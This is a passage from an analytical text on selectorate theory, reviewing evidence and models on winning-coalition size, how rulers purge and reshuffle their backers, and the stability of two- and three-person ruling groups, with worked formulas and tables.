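### Counting votes in Tanzania

*Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, measures the size of the winning coalition (W) with vote counts instead of expert scores. It compares the country's 119 districts after the 2005 election, in which the ruling party, Chama Cha Mapinduzi, won the most presidential votes in every district. Under a rule that the candidate with the most votes wins, the party needed one more vote than the runner-up in each district. The study therefore uses the runner-up's total as W, regardless of the ruling party's actual majority.

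They then looked at eight outcomes. Vouchers for subsidised maize seed, the value of those vouchers and spending on road construction represented private goods. Income equality, electricity in homes, education spending, access to health care and low infant mortality represented public goods. The regressions controlled for poverty, maize production and population. Every outcome except education spending varied with W as the theory predicts. The ruling party's own vote total, tested in place of W, had a significant effect on only two outcomes.

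The effects are moderate. On the study's coefficients, a district with twice the W of another, and otherwise like it, had

- 38 per cent lower odds of receiving vouchers
- vouchers worth 20 per cent less, if it received any
- 14 per cent more health facilities per person
- 33 per cent more homes with electricity
- 5 per cent lower infant mortality.

(The study's own text gives bigger figures for some of these, such as a 69 per cent fall in the chance of vouchers, because it reads the coefficient directly as the effect of a doubling.)

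This is a better measure of W than a five-point score, and a comparison within one country removes many national differences. But the runner-up's vote also measures the opposition's strength. If opposition voters are more common in towns, and towns already have hospitals and power lines, the same pattern would appear without any decision by the government. The study has data from only one period, so it can't account for what each district had before 2005. This makes the voucher result more convincing than the results for electricity and infant mortality, because the government hands out vouchers afresh, while the other two take decades to change. Roads are an awkward example of a private good because anyone can drive on them, a problem acknowledged in the study.

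W in the data ranges from about 1,500 votes to about 234,000, a ratio of roughly 150 to one. A coalition of three backers would be 500 times smaller than the smallest one, small enough that the government could pay each backer individually.

### Setting the coalition size in a laboratory

An experiment can separate the effect of W from the effects of wealth and democracy because the experimenter sets the coalition rule. In *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory*, Andrew Bausch had leaders of laboratory groups play a game against other groups and divide the winnings among their own members. The leaders then stood for re-selection under rules that required either a large or a small coalition. Their choices between public and private goods matched the theory's prediction.

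In later rounds, members who had supported a small-coalition leader received more private goods than members who had not, but supporting a large-coalition leader brought no such reward. Small-coalition leaders also kept more for themselves as the experiment went on. Bausch takes this as a sign that leaders narrow their coalitions once they have consolidated power.

The leaders in the laboratory behaved more like the rulers in Bueno de Mesquita's Harvard talk than like the ruler in the 2002 model, who has no spare backers to drop. The experiment also supports the loyalty norm directly, because past supporters could expect future payments from the same leader. But an autocrat's backer who chooses the wrong leader may lose his life, not just some money as in the experiment, and fear could make him either more loyal or quicker to act against the leader first.

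### One king with two coalitions

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who founded selectorate theory, use Leopold II as their example of a ruler with a minuscule coalition. He was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909, and for most of that time he also owned the Congo. They treat his rule of the two countries as a kind of natural experiment, because the same man faced different political institutions in each.

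In Belgium, Leopold II had to work with elected governments. He helped bring in the vote for all adult men, and he supported a large programme of public works in 1886 and a law protecting women and children in 1889. During his reign, workers gained the right to strike, trade grew and the country industrialised quickly.

In the Congo, Leopold II needed only the support of the Force Publique. His agents used forced labour to collect ivory and then rubber, and they beat, maimed or killed people who missed their quotas. As many as 10 million people may have died. He built roads where they helped get rubber to market, and his regime sent almost no goods to the Congo except weapons.

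The comparison is good evidence against one rival explanation, that benevolent rulers provide public goods and cruel ones do not. Leopold had the same character in Brussels as in the Congo, yet he governed Belgium tolerably. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of coalition size, because nearly everything else differed too. The Congolese were a conquered people whom he never visited. He could sell their rubber abroad even if they were sick and uneducated, whereas Belgian industry needed healthy, educated workers. A colonial governor answerable to a large coalition in Europe might also have treated the Congolese badly, since they had no vote there.

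The way Leopold lost the Congo doesn't fit the model either. His small coalition in Africa held, and no challenger bought off the Force Publique. The pressure came from outsiders, who noticed that ships left the Congo with great wealth and brought in little but arms. The atrocities became impossible to deny, and in 1908 he reluctantly handed the territory to the Belgian government.

### Comparing autocracies with one another

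Testing the predictions for a coalition of three means comparing autocracies with one another, and the evidence there is much thinner. The Polity-based W score and the democracy score correlate almost perfectly at the democratic and autocratic extremes, but the correlation is 0.63 in between. The theory's founders take the weaker correlation as a sign that W measures something the democracy score doesn't, but it may partly reflect how the points are awarded. A civilian dictatorship scores at least 0.25 for being civilian, while a junta can score 0, so comparing their scores mostly compares civilian with military rule. Gallagher and Hanson (2015) doubt that formal institutions identify the coalition in an autocracy, and that doubt applies fully here because both indexes measure only formal institutions.

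The theory's founders, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, did test one prediction among small-coalition rulers, that looking after the public can shorten a ruler's time in office. They compared rulers who had both peace and fast income growth with rulers who had a large black-market premium, the gap between the official exchange rate and the street rate. Such a gap makes access to dollars at the official rate a valuable favour. Small-coalition rulers with a large premium had a 10 per cent chance of lasting 19 years, while those with peace and growth had the same chance of lasting only 13.5 years.

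The pattern reverses at the median, where small-coalition rulers with growth and peace lasted five years and those with a black market in currency lasted four. Good policy therefore seems to help early on and corruption later, although a ruler who has survived for 15 years may have had more time to let the black market grow. "Small coalition" here means any score below 0.75, a category that ranges from juntas to partly competitive republics.

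Comparing Hong Kong with Singapore helps separate the effect of coalition size from that of loyalty. Wong (2017) treated Hong Kong's 1997 handover from Britain to China as an external shock and used Singapore to estimate what would have happened without it. Public goods increased with the size of the coalition, while private goods changed only when supporters' loyalty changed as well. This fits the calculations for a coalition of one, in which the payment needed to keep a backer depends far more on how many people could replace him than on W. But neither city had a ruler with only a handful of backers, and two cities are limited evidence for a general rule about payments.

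In a 2025 paper reviewed in a V-Dem policy brief, Knutsen and colleagues argue that the diversity of the groups backing a regime matters for its survival, as well as their size. This supports Gallagher and Hanson's other complaint, that the theory leaves out who is in the coalition.

### Whether rulers keep their coalitions minimal

The models assume that a ruler keeps exactly as many backers as he needs. Cabinets are one of the few sources of evidence on this because lists of their members exist, and the Tanzanian study provides some figures.

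Tanzania's parliament had 323 seats after the 2005 election, so a majority was 162. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith calculate that the president's party needed to win 111 of the 232 directly elected seats. Parties receive the 75 seats reserved for women in proportion to their elected seats, so 111 elected seats would bring about 36 reserved ones. The president could also rely on 16 other members, most of them his appointees. The party won about 96 more elected seats than it needed, which brought about 32 more reserved seats, so the president needed the support of only 79 or 80 directly elected members. They report that he brought about that many members into his cabinet.

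The match is striking, but it depends on who counts as part of the coalition. The calculation leaves out the reserved and appointed members because they owe the president their seats and will vote for him anyway. Yet he would have no majority without them, and the theory defines W as the number of people whose support a ruler needs, however well he rewards them. By that definition, his parliamentary coalition was still 162. The figures suggest that he saved his best rewards for the members who had other options.

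Francois, Rainer and Trebbi have studied African cabinets over a longer period. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite their work to support the claim that established rulers have already replaced supporters they distrust with people they feel safer with. But evidence about reshuffles doesn't show how many ministers a ruler needs. A ruler who replaces ten ministers with ten others may need all of them or only three, and the list of ministers would be the same in both cases.

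### How far the evidence reaches

If a junta of three became a dictatorship resting on one general, neither index would necessarily change, because the election body would be no more autonomous, parties would still be banned and the military would still control the succession. A ruler with no backers could even score higher than the junta. If he were a civilian, he would get at least 0.25 on the Polity scale, and power that didn't pass through a family, an army or a party would count as less closed on the V-Dem index. Anyone who read these scores as headcounts would wrongly conclude that this ruler had the larger coalition.

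A better index would not help much in testing the prediction about public goods. In the repeated-game example, going from ten backers to one cuts spending on public goods by only 0.1 per cent of revenue. That effect is too small to find in figures for life expectancy, which wars, harvests and foreign aid affect far more. Nearly all of the fall in spending occurs between 500 backers and ten, and that larger fall could plausibly show up in national statistics. The surviving results on health and education concern contrasts of roughly that kind.

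The predictions that do change sharply as the coalition shrinks to its last few members concern how much each backer receives and how much more he receives if nobody else can do his job. The Tanzanian vouchers come closest to testing what a backer receives, but they went to districts with thousands of voters. To test these predictions, researchers would need to know what each member of an inner circle received and how many people could have replaced him. They could get both in a laboratory experiment by setting W at one and varying the number of substitutes. For real rulers, they would have to gather the evidence from histories and court papers, a few men at a time.

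## Estimating the risk that a backer is purged or replaced

The calculations of what a ruler pays assume that a loyal backer keeps his place for as long as the ruler survives, but real rulers dismiss, jail and shoot people who never betrayed them. A backer can lose his place because a new ruler leaves him out, or because his current ruler replaces him or no longer needs anyone in that place.

| Risk | When it arises | What it depends on | W afterwards |
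|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | the ruler falls | how W compares with S | unchanged |
| Reshuffle | the ruler finds that he distrusts a backer | how many people he trusts and how fast he finds out | unchanged |
| Contraction | the ruler can manage with fewer backers | mainly whether he fears a coup | smaller |

People may call any of these a purge, but only a contraction changes how many people the ruler needs.

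### Exclusion when a ruler falls

A backer faces the risk of exclusion under a new ruler, 1 − W/S, only if the current ruler falls. His risk in any one year is therefore the chance that the ruler falls that year multiplied by 1 − W/S. With ten backers and a selectorate of 1,000, 1 − W/S is 99 per cent, but if the ruler has a 5 per cent chance of falling that year, the backer's annual risk is just under 5 per cent. With a selectorate of only 20, it would be 2.5 per cent.

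In the 2002 model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a new ruler chooses his lasting coalition by affinity alone, so a backer who stood by the old ruler is as likely to get a place as one who betrayed him. The loyal backer misses only the payment that the challenger made to his helpers. Real rulers may be less forgiving, but even in the model, the fall of a ruler with a small coalition ruins most of his backers, whether or not they had any part in it.

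Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* finds that the expectation that a ruler will die soon greatly increases the chance of his overthrow, especially where the coalition is small. The backers of a dying ruler can't protect their income by staying loyal, because they will soon face exclusion anyway. They may do better by choosing his successor themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give the example of Robert Mugabe. Zimbabwe's army and elite supported him for decades while the economy collapsed, but turned on him after 37 years, when his health was failing and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

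### Reshuffles under a ruler who stays

The 2002 model allows for only one reshuffle, when a new ruler takes office. Melnick and colleagues spread the reshuffle over his whole reign, as he gradually finds out whom he trusts. Both the ruler and his backers slow this process. The ruler assures each backer of his trust until the day he replaces them, because a backer who expects to be dismissed is dangerous, and the backers behave as they think he would like.

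The model describes this with three quantities.

- a is the share of people whom the ruler would trust if he knew them fully.
- q is the chance, in each period, that he sees through a backer whom he would not trust.
- t is the number of periods he has already been in office.

He never mistakes a trustworthy backer for an untrustworthy one. After t periods, all the backers he would trust are still there, and they make up a of the original coalition. Of the others, who started as 1 − a, only (1 − a)(1 − q)^t have escaped notice. In the next period he catches a fraction q of those, so the chance that a remaining backer loses his place is

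r = q(1 − a)(1 − q)^t / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)^t]

Suppose the ruler would trust 30 per cent of people and has a 20 per cent chance each year of seeing through each of the others.

| Years in office, t | Risk in the coming year, r | Original backers still in place | Share of those whom he would trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 100% | 30% |
| 5 | 9% | 53% | 57% |
| 10 | 4% | 38% | 80% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 31% | 97% |

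The yearly risk looks moderate even at the start, but it adds up. Nearly two thirds of the people who put this ruler in power are gone after ten years. Those who remain are fairly safe, because surviving that long is good evidence that he likes them.

The faster the ruler learns, the more the risk to a backer is concentrated in the early years. If q is 50 per cent, a backer's annual risk of losing his place is 35 per cent in the first year but only 3 per cent after five years. If q is 5 per cent, the risk starts at 3.5 per cent and is still about 3 per cent after ten years.

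In the model, the ruler has also watched possible replacements as closely as his own backers, so a man who joins in the eleventh year faces the same 4 per cent risk as a veteran. If the ruler knew nothing about him, the newcomer's risk would be 14 per cent, as it was for everyone at the start.

### What coalition size changes

The formula does not include W, the size of the winning coalition, which implies that a backer in a coalition of ten is no more likely to lose his place in a reshuffle than a backer in a coalition of 500. But he loses much more if it happens. In the worked example of the repeated game, where a public good costs 100, a backer who drops out of a coalition of 500 loses about a sixth of his welfare. A backer who drops out of a coalition of ten loses 91 per cent, and a sole backer loses 99 per cent. Melnick and colleagues add that removal from a small coalition can mean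 the gulag or death, while in a large coalition it may only mean that some group stops receiving favourable regulations.

The model leaves out W by assumption, not because of a finding in data. If q is 1 and a equals W/S, the risk in the first period is 1 − W/S, the same as the exclusion risk in the 2002 model. In that model the ruler ranks everyone and keeps the top W, so he is choosier when he needs fewer people. In the newer model he trusts the same share of people whether he needs ten or a thousand. A real ruler who needs ten people and has thousands to choose from could set a higher standard, which would lower a and raise the risk. He would also get to know ten people faster than a thousand, which would raise q and lead to earlier dismissals. Either change would make the early years more dangerous for backers in a small coalition.

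The formula also gives the share of backers that a ruler would remove from a very large group, which is a poor guide to what will happen to three people.

### Jang Song-thaek and Castro's first cabinet

Melnick and colleagues use North Korea and Cuba to illustrate the danger backers face early in a leader's rule. Kim Jong-un ousted his uncle, Jang Song-thaek, about a year after consolidating his power. Jang had been instrumental in Kim's rise, was a close adviser and may have been a potential rival. In Cuba, by their count, two of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in 1959 were out of office by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. Several of his closest associates from the revolution were executed soon after his victory.

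Six of the 21 ministers left within two years. That is 29 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that the example above gives for the first two years. The match is partly luck, since nobody estimated a and q from Cuban data. Departures rose from the first year to the second, while the formula predicts a fall, although a difference of two among 21 men means little. A minister also may not be a backer in the theory's sense, since Castro may have been able to stay in power without him.

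Jang's removal is hard to classify because it would look the same whether Kim then depended on somebody else in the same way (a reshuffle) or no longer needed anyone in that role (a contraction).

### The evidence on time in office

The model predicts that a ruler can pay a backer less as the backer's place becomes safer. Suppose that place will be worth 10 next year if the backer keeps it and nothing if he loses it, and that he values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. His prospects are worth about 7.7 now if his risk of removal is 14 per cent, and about 8.6 if it is 4 per cent. In the model, the ruler cuts the backer's current pay by less than this improvement, so the backer is more loyal despite the lower pay, and the ruler is safer. Loyal backers are also more willing to put down an uprising, which gives the ruler less reason to placate the public.

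Melnick and colleagues tested this with data from 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for the previous year's score on the coalition index built from V-Dem's ratings. Their measure of total rewards adds ratings for public-sector corruption, equal access to public services and freedom of assembly. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations.

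| Outcome | Ruler goes from first to tenth year | Coalition index goes from 0.4 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | −0.13 | +1.0 |
| Equal access to public services | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Private goods as a share of public and private goods | +0.1 | −0.25 |
| Freedom of assembly | −0.2 | +1.2 |

All four effects of time in office are in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with those of coalition size. When each ruler was compared only with himself over time, just the effects on freedom of assembly and torture remained significant. Spending on health, education and defence also moved in the predicted direction, but not significantly.

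These tests measure what rulers provide, and the data don't include a count of dismissals. They support a consequence of the formula for r but don't show that backers become safer at the rate it implies. Melnick and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that a new ruler starts with more backers than he needs and drops the spare ones as he gains confidence. They address it by controlling for coalition size, but the index doesn't count people, so a ruler could drop 30 of his 40 cronies without changing it. The decline in rewards could therefore come from cuts to the coalition that the index misses.

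### Contraction as a defence against coups

A ruler who wants to shrink his coalition has to make some backers unnecessary before he removes them, for example by building a second security force so that the army's commander can no longer bring him down alone. Dismissing a backer does not by itself reduce W, the number of backers he needs. If he needs ten and dismisses one without replacing him, he has nine and still needs ten, so a challenger who can assemble ten will defeat him.

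*Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) extends selectorate theory to explain when a ruler would purge backers. Its model combines threats from ordinary challengers, coups and revolutions with shocks to the ruler's health, the economy and government revenue. The ruler can respond by purging backers, democratising, or providing more public or private goods.

A ruler's best response depends on who threatens him. If the public may rise up, he can enlarge the coalition and provide more public goods, so that people have less reason to rebel. If his own backers may stage a coup, he can purge the disloyal ones, which also frees money for those who remain. A ruler who fears both equally has to gamble on one response, because he can't enlarge the coalition and shrink it at the same time.

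The threats also reinforce each other. Backers who doubt that the ruler will survive an uprising have less reason to defend him. They may let the rebels win, or remove him themselves to end the unrest and save their own positions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan, whose own coalitions deposed them in 2019 after weeks of mass protests. A ruler in this position might want to purge the backers he needs to put down the protests.

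### Testing whether fear of a coup shrinks the coalition

In their 2022 study of institutional change, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested these predictions in two stages. They first estimated the risk of a coup (successful or failed), a revolution or a change of ruler in each country and year. The estimates used the coalition index, protests, the ruler's health, age and time in office, and the country's income, growth and population. They then related these risks, across 162 countries, to the change in the coalition index from the year before to two years after.

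| What changes | Estimated change in the coalition index (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Predicted risk of a coup goes from zero to certainty | −0.392 |
| A coup or coup attempt takes place | −0.056 |
| Predicted risk of a revolution goes from zero to certainty | +0.139 |
| A revolution takes place | no clear change |

As the theory predicts, rulers at risk of a coup tend to narrow their governments, and rulers at risk of a revolution tend to open them. The first two figures can't be compared directly, although the one for coup risk is seven times the one for an actual coup. The risk figure describes a rise from no risk to certainty, and nobody is ever certain beforehand that a coup will happen. A rise of ten percentage points in the predicted risk lowers the index by about 0.04, and a rise of about 14 points matches the effect of an actual coup.

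Bueno de Mesquita and Smith nevertheless think that anticipation matters more, an idea that also runs through their later book, *Anticipating Instability*. Their best evidence is a second set of estimates, which allows the effects to vary with coalition size. In these estimates, actual coups have no clear average effect on the index, but the predicted risk of a coup is still associated with contraction in mid-sized coalitions.

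That second set also shows that the study reveals little about very small coalitions. The predicted risk of a coup has its strongest effect at an index score of about 0.46. The effect fades as the score falls, disappears at about 0.1 and turns slightly positive below that, partly because a government at the bottom of the scale can only move up. The study therefore provides no evidence that a ruler who fears a coup would cut ten backers to three.

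The paper describes a fall in the index as a purge, but the index rates institutions. The evidence therefore supports the claim that rulers at risk of a coup restrict political competition. Unless restricting competition and removing backers usually go together, it doesn't support the claim that these rulers remove their own backers.

The first stage is also weak, explaining about 3 per cent of the variation in coups apart from lasting differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reply that the theory predicts this, because rulers who see a coup coming act to prevent it. That may be right, but a model that missed the main causes of coups would produce the same low figure.

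A high risk of a coup gives a ruler a reason to purge, but not necessarily the opportunity. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, starts from the fact that only some dictators remove rivals to weaken the elite's ability to stage a coup. One obstacle is that the intended victims may strike first. A ruler whose backers are strong enough to overthrow him has the best reason to purge them, but also runs the greatest danger in trying. If so, some of the most frightened rulers would leave their coalitions alone, and the average effect of fear on purges would understate how much these rulers wanted to shrink their coalitions.

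### Why backers may consent

A ruler can purge backers more easily if those who remain help him or at least stand aside. The welfare figures from the repeated game show when they would do so. Suppose he wants to cut his coalition from 100 backers to ten. Each backer's welfare is now 2.80. After the cut, it will be 3.64 for each of the ten who stay and 0.33 for each of the 90 who go.

A backer who is sure of staying gains 0.84 in every round. One who thinks that the ruler will choose at random has a 10 per cent chance of staying, so he expects

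0.1 × 3.64 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.66

which is less than a quarter of what he has now. To prefer the cut, he needs a chance of about 75 per cent.

Only ten of the hundred will stay, so their chances of staying must add up to ten, and no more than 13 people can have a chance of 75 per cent or better. If everyone judged his own position correctly, the other 87 or more would oppose the purge. A ruler therefore depends on secrecy, or on backers who overestimate their safety. The false assurances in the model of Melnick and colleagues would help him. If each of the hundred believed that he was 80 per cent safe, all of them would favour the purge, even though it would ruin 90 of them.

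The calculation assumes that a purged backer becomes an ordinary member of the public. If he expects prison or death instead, he needs a higher chance of keeping his place before he consents. Lowering the value of being purged from 0.33 to −10 raises that chance from 75 to 94 per cent. Violence therefore makes consent harder to get, though it also leaves fewer victims able to join a challenger.

Whether surviving backers gain from a purge also depends on its size. A backer's welfare is lowest in a coalition of about 50, so a small cut from 100 leaves the survivors worse off. If the ruler cut to 90, their welfare would fall from 2.80 to 2.74. They gain only if he cuts to about 24 or fewer. On these figures, a ruler who wants his backers' consent would do better with one deep purge than a series of small ones, at least until the coalition is below 50.

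Backers could also gain by enlarging the coalition instead of through a purge. If it grew from 100 to about 205, every present member would have the same welfare as the ten survivors of the purge, and none would have to lose his place. But the ruler would then spend about 893 per round instead of 121. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's claim that members of mid-sized coalitions may support either a purge or liberalisation. It also shows why the ruler and most of his backers would disagree about which to choose.

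### When the danger is greatest

Selectorate theory describes rulers with small coalitions as secure and their backers as loyal, yet such rulers are known for purges. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the loyalty norm concerns how backers behave towards the ruler and gives him no reason to be loyal to them. If anything, a backer who would lose almost everything by defecting is safe to dismiss, provided that the ruler can replace him.

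Timing explains most of the remaining differences in a backer's risk. A ruler makes many of his decisions about whom to keep in his first years, when he knows his backers least. He shrinks the coalition when he fears a coup, and that fear can arise in any year. Between these times, a small coalition can stay together for a long time.

An analyst can combine the three risks for a particular backer. Let h be the chance that the ruler falls this year and c the chance that the backer loses his place in a contraction if the ruler survives. Then, treating reshuffles and contractions as independent,

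yearly risk = 1 − [h × W/S + (1 − h)(1 − c)(1 − r)]

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the ruler falls but his successor keeps the backer. The second is the chance that the ruler survives and the backer keeps his place through both a possible contraction and a reshuffle. The next table applies the formula to a coalition of ten from a selectorate of 1,000. The value of r comes from the earlier example, while the values of h and c are invented for illustration.

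| Situation | h | c | r | Backer's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 0% | 14% | 22.5% |
| Eleventh year, no threat | 3% | 0% | 4% | 6.9% |
| Eleventh year, ruler fears a coup | 10% | 25% | 4% | 35.1% |

In a calm eleventh year the backer is about three times as safe as he was at the start. A coup scare makes him less safe than he has ever been, although the ruler trusts him as much as before. W and S are the same in all three rows, so an observer who knew only those two numbers would miss the difference.

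Some independent evidence supports the early danger. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) cites research showing that dictators purge elites, including military ones, after coups. It argues that the choice of victims depends on costs and benefits, which would make the risk vary between backers, and r does not allow for that variation.

The evidence that rulers themselves become safer with time in office is mixed. At an index score of 0.3, the first-stage estimates in the 2022 study imply that a ruler with ten years in office is about ten percentage points less likely to lose power in a given year than a ruler with one year. The difference is about four points for coups alone, and none of the coefficients used to calculate it is clearly different from zero.

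Shih and Liu give a reason to expect the opposite pattern. In their model, a dictator has to tolerate threatening lieutenants because they are skilled at dealing with dangers to the regime. The lieutenants can then build their own power bases, which can later lead to purges, coups or civil war. Melnick and colleagues treat long service as evidence that the ruler trusts a man, but in Shih and Liu's model it may also have given him time to become a rival.

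Long service could make some backers safer and others less safe. A courtier with no troops might become safer over time, while a general who commanded the same garrison for a decade might become more dangerous to the ruler and so more likely to be removed. Separate records of appointment and dismissal dates for backers with and without armed followers would help to show which effect is stronger.

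## Ruling groups of two or three people

In their selectorate formulas, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat all backers alike, whether courtiers or generals with their own garrisons, partly to keep the mathematics manageable. But in a coalition of three, one unusually strong member can decide the result.

### Where the selectorate assumptions fail

Suppose a ruler can survive with the support of the army commander alone, or of the police chief and the head of the palace guard together. By the theory's definition his W is one, but if the commander deserts him he needs two people. Equal pay for all three would probably give the commander too little and the other two more than they could demand.

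The formulas also assume that backers choose between two offers and can't bargain, so the ruler can pay the least that will keep them. In the worked example of the repeated game, three backers cost him 106 out of a revenue of 10,000. If he couldn't replace any of them, and each could refuse to serve until offered better terms, the four men would have equally strong bargaining positions, and an equal split would give each 2,500. Backers whom the ruler could replace would get less than that, but possibly much more than the formula's 35 or so each.

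The newer model of Melnick and colleagues also has a problem with small numbers, because for convenience it treats the coalition as a continuous mass instead of separate people. They say that the results would be similar for a large finite number of backers, because averages are then reliable. In the earlier example, a new ruler replaces 14 per cent of his backers in his first year. If he has 1,000 backers, that means 140 dismissals, give or take 20. If he has three, there is a 64 per cent chance that he dismisses nobody, a 31 per cent chance that he dismisses one and a 5 per cent chance that he dismisses two or more.

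Backers in these models can't form plots of their own either. They can leave the ruler for a challenger, or in the newer model vote to depose him, but two of them can't combine to remove the third.

### A model in which members expel each other

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), published in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, presents a model of such plots. The model has no separate ruler. Everyone in the ruling group has some power, which may represent troops, money or followers, and any part of the group with more than half of the group's total power can expel the rest. Those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power, so each gets a larger share after an expulsion.

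Members look ahead before they act. Someone who helps to expel a colleague today may be expelled tomorrow, and he will refuse to help if he expects that. A ruling group therefore lasts unless some part of it

- has more than half of the group's power, and
- would itself last after expelling the others.

The definition refers to itself, but it isn't circular, because the part is always smaller than the whole group. An analyst can start with one person, who always lasts because nobody is left to expel him, and work up to larger groups.

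If two people have powers of 3 and 4, the stronger expels the weaker, because he has more than half of the total power (4 out of 7) and would stay in power alone. The same happens with any two people of unequal power, however small the difference.

In a group of three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the total is 12, so it takes more than 6 to expel anyone. Nobody has that much alone, but any two of them together do.

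| Plotters | Victim | Plotters' power | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 7 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 8 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 expels 4 |

In a ruling group of three, two members must work together to remove the third. The stronger of the two would then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses to join the plot and the group of three remains stable.

If a fourth person with a power of 10 joins them, the total is 22 and expelling anyone takes more than 11. The newcomer is stronger than any two of the others combined, so he could later expel anyone who helped him without needing support. The three original members have 12 between them and know they can last as a trio, so they expel him. He would have been safer with less power, or with more than half of the total.

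### Groups of equals

When members are nearly equal in power, only groups of certain sizes last. A group of two fails because one member is always slightly stronger, while a group of three lasts for the reason just given. A group of four fails because three members can expel the fourth and then stay together. Groups of five and six fail in the same way (in a group of six, the three strongest have slightly more than half of the power). The next size that lasts is seven, because three members are too few to take over, and any four, five or six would fall apart. The pattern continues with 15, 31 and so on, each size being one more than double the previous size.

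The answer changes if the members have exactly equal power. A pair then lasts because neither member has more than half the power. A trio fails because any two members can expel the third without fear that one of them will then expel the other. The sizes that last are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

Acemoglu and colleagues predict that three-person juntas or councils should be more common than two-person ones. This holds if even a slight advantage is enough to expel a partner. Two people are unlikely to have exactly equal power, but they might still be too evenly matched for either to risk a fight. Counting juntas would be a poor test of the prediction, because there are other reasons to have three members. Three people can't tie in a vote, and many armed forces have three services, each of which may want a seat.

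### How fear of the next purge protects a trio

The group in this model includes the ruler, whereas W, the size of the winning coalition in selectorate theory, excludes the ruler. A ruling pair is therefore a ruler with a coalition of one, and a trio is a ruler with a coalition of two.

Suppose the ruler has a power of 5 and his two backers have 3 and 4. He needs only one of them, since either would give him more than half of the total power. According to selectorate theory, a ruler keeps no more backers than he needs, so he should drop one. With a thousand possible replacements, the repeated-game formula gives spending of about 104 for two backers and 102 for one, so the ruler saves very little. But the remaining backer's welfare rises from 7.3 to 10.1, which gives him a good reason to help remove the other.

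In the small-group model, the same backer refuses because purging his colleague would remove his own protection, and the ruler could then expel him too. The selectorate formula leaves out this danger because W is fixed. Under that assumption, a ruler who needs one backer today still needs one tomorrow, so the survivor of a purge keeps his higher pay until the ruler finds a better man.

In selectorate theory, backers stay loyal because they fear what a new ruler would do to them. The members of a trio are instead kept from moving against one another by mutual fear, which protects the backers as well as the ruler.

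### What would end the protection

If the ruler's power grew from 5 to 8, he would outweigh his two backers together and could expel both without help. The death of one backer is just as dangerous to the other, so each has an interest in the other's health. If the backer with a power of 3 died of natural causes, the other would face the ruler alone and be expelled.

Trust between two members has the same effect. If the ruler and one backer were brothers who would never turn on each other, they could safely expel the third member. The model rules this out by assuming that no promise binds a member once the balance of power has changed.

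A rule that makes expulsion harder can also destroy a trio. Suppose that expelling anyone takes more than 60 per cent of a group's power, perhaps because victims fight back. The members with power 4 and 5 hold 75 per cent of the trio's power, so they can still expel the member with 3. The stronger of the two would then hold only 56 per cent of the pair's power and could not expel his partner. Because the partner would be safe, he is willing to join the plot. The trio becomes stable again only if expulsion takes more than 75 per cent, because then no pair can expel the third member.

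A short-sighted member may join a plot even though he knows that his partner will later expel him. If the member with a power of 3 helps to expel the strongest, he receives 3/7 of the spoils until his own expulsion, instead of 1/4 in every round. If he is expelled after one round and gets nothing afterwards, he gains only if he values the next round's benefits at less than about 42 per cent of this round's. A member who wrongly thought that he was the stronger partner might join however patient he was.

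The protection also works better against shrinking the group than against replacing a member. The ruler and the stronger backer could replace the man whose power is 3 with someone whose power is 2. The ruler would then have 5 out of 11, still less than half, so the remaining backer would be as safe as before and both would have a larger share. The model doesn't let anyone join after an expulsion, but real rulers can usually find a replacement. A trio might therefore stay the same size for years while the person in its weakest position changes.

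Shih, Zhang and Liu, in *Threats and Political Instability in Authoritarian Regimes*, object that the model is so general that it is vague about when and why part of a group breaks away. The examples support this, since stability depends entirely on each member's power and the model doesn't explain how that power changes. The model also leaves out the work members do, so in the model the survivors lose nothing by expelling a partner, even though he may be the only one who knows how to run the army.

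### Choosing between able and safe aides

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Egorov and Sonin model an adviser who observes an outside threat and tells the ruler what it would take to defeat it. A clever adviser can also work out whether he would gain from the ruler's fall, and if he would, he misreports the size of the threat. A duller adviser makes more honest mistakes but is worse at calculating when betrayal would benefit him, so the ruler may prefer him.

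In a hypothetical example, a ruler chooses between an able adviser, who judges a threat correctly 90 per cent of the time, and a dull one, who does so 60 per cent of the time. The ruler survives only if he receives a correct and honest report. The dull adviser never betrays him, so the ruler's chance of survival with that adviser is 0.6. If the able adviser betrays him with probability b, his chance is 0.9 × (1 − b). The dull adviser is therefore the better choice when b is above one third.

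In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called this a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. Egorov and Sonin's survey of recent research, *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), still lists the hiring of loyalists for posts that require competence as a common pattern, and explains it by the ruler's wish to survive.

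Shih and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for rulers who face threats to the regime's existence. In their model, the ruler and his lieutenant have different skills, such as fighting foreign enemies and finding domestic ones, and each crisis calls for one of these skills. A person of low ability can handle a weak crisis, but a strong one destroys the regime unless the person responsible is highly able. A new lieutenant knows his own ability, but the ruler can't judge it until the lieutenant has handled a crisis. If the lieutenant proves mediocre, the ruler dismisses him at once, because a replacement might be better.

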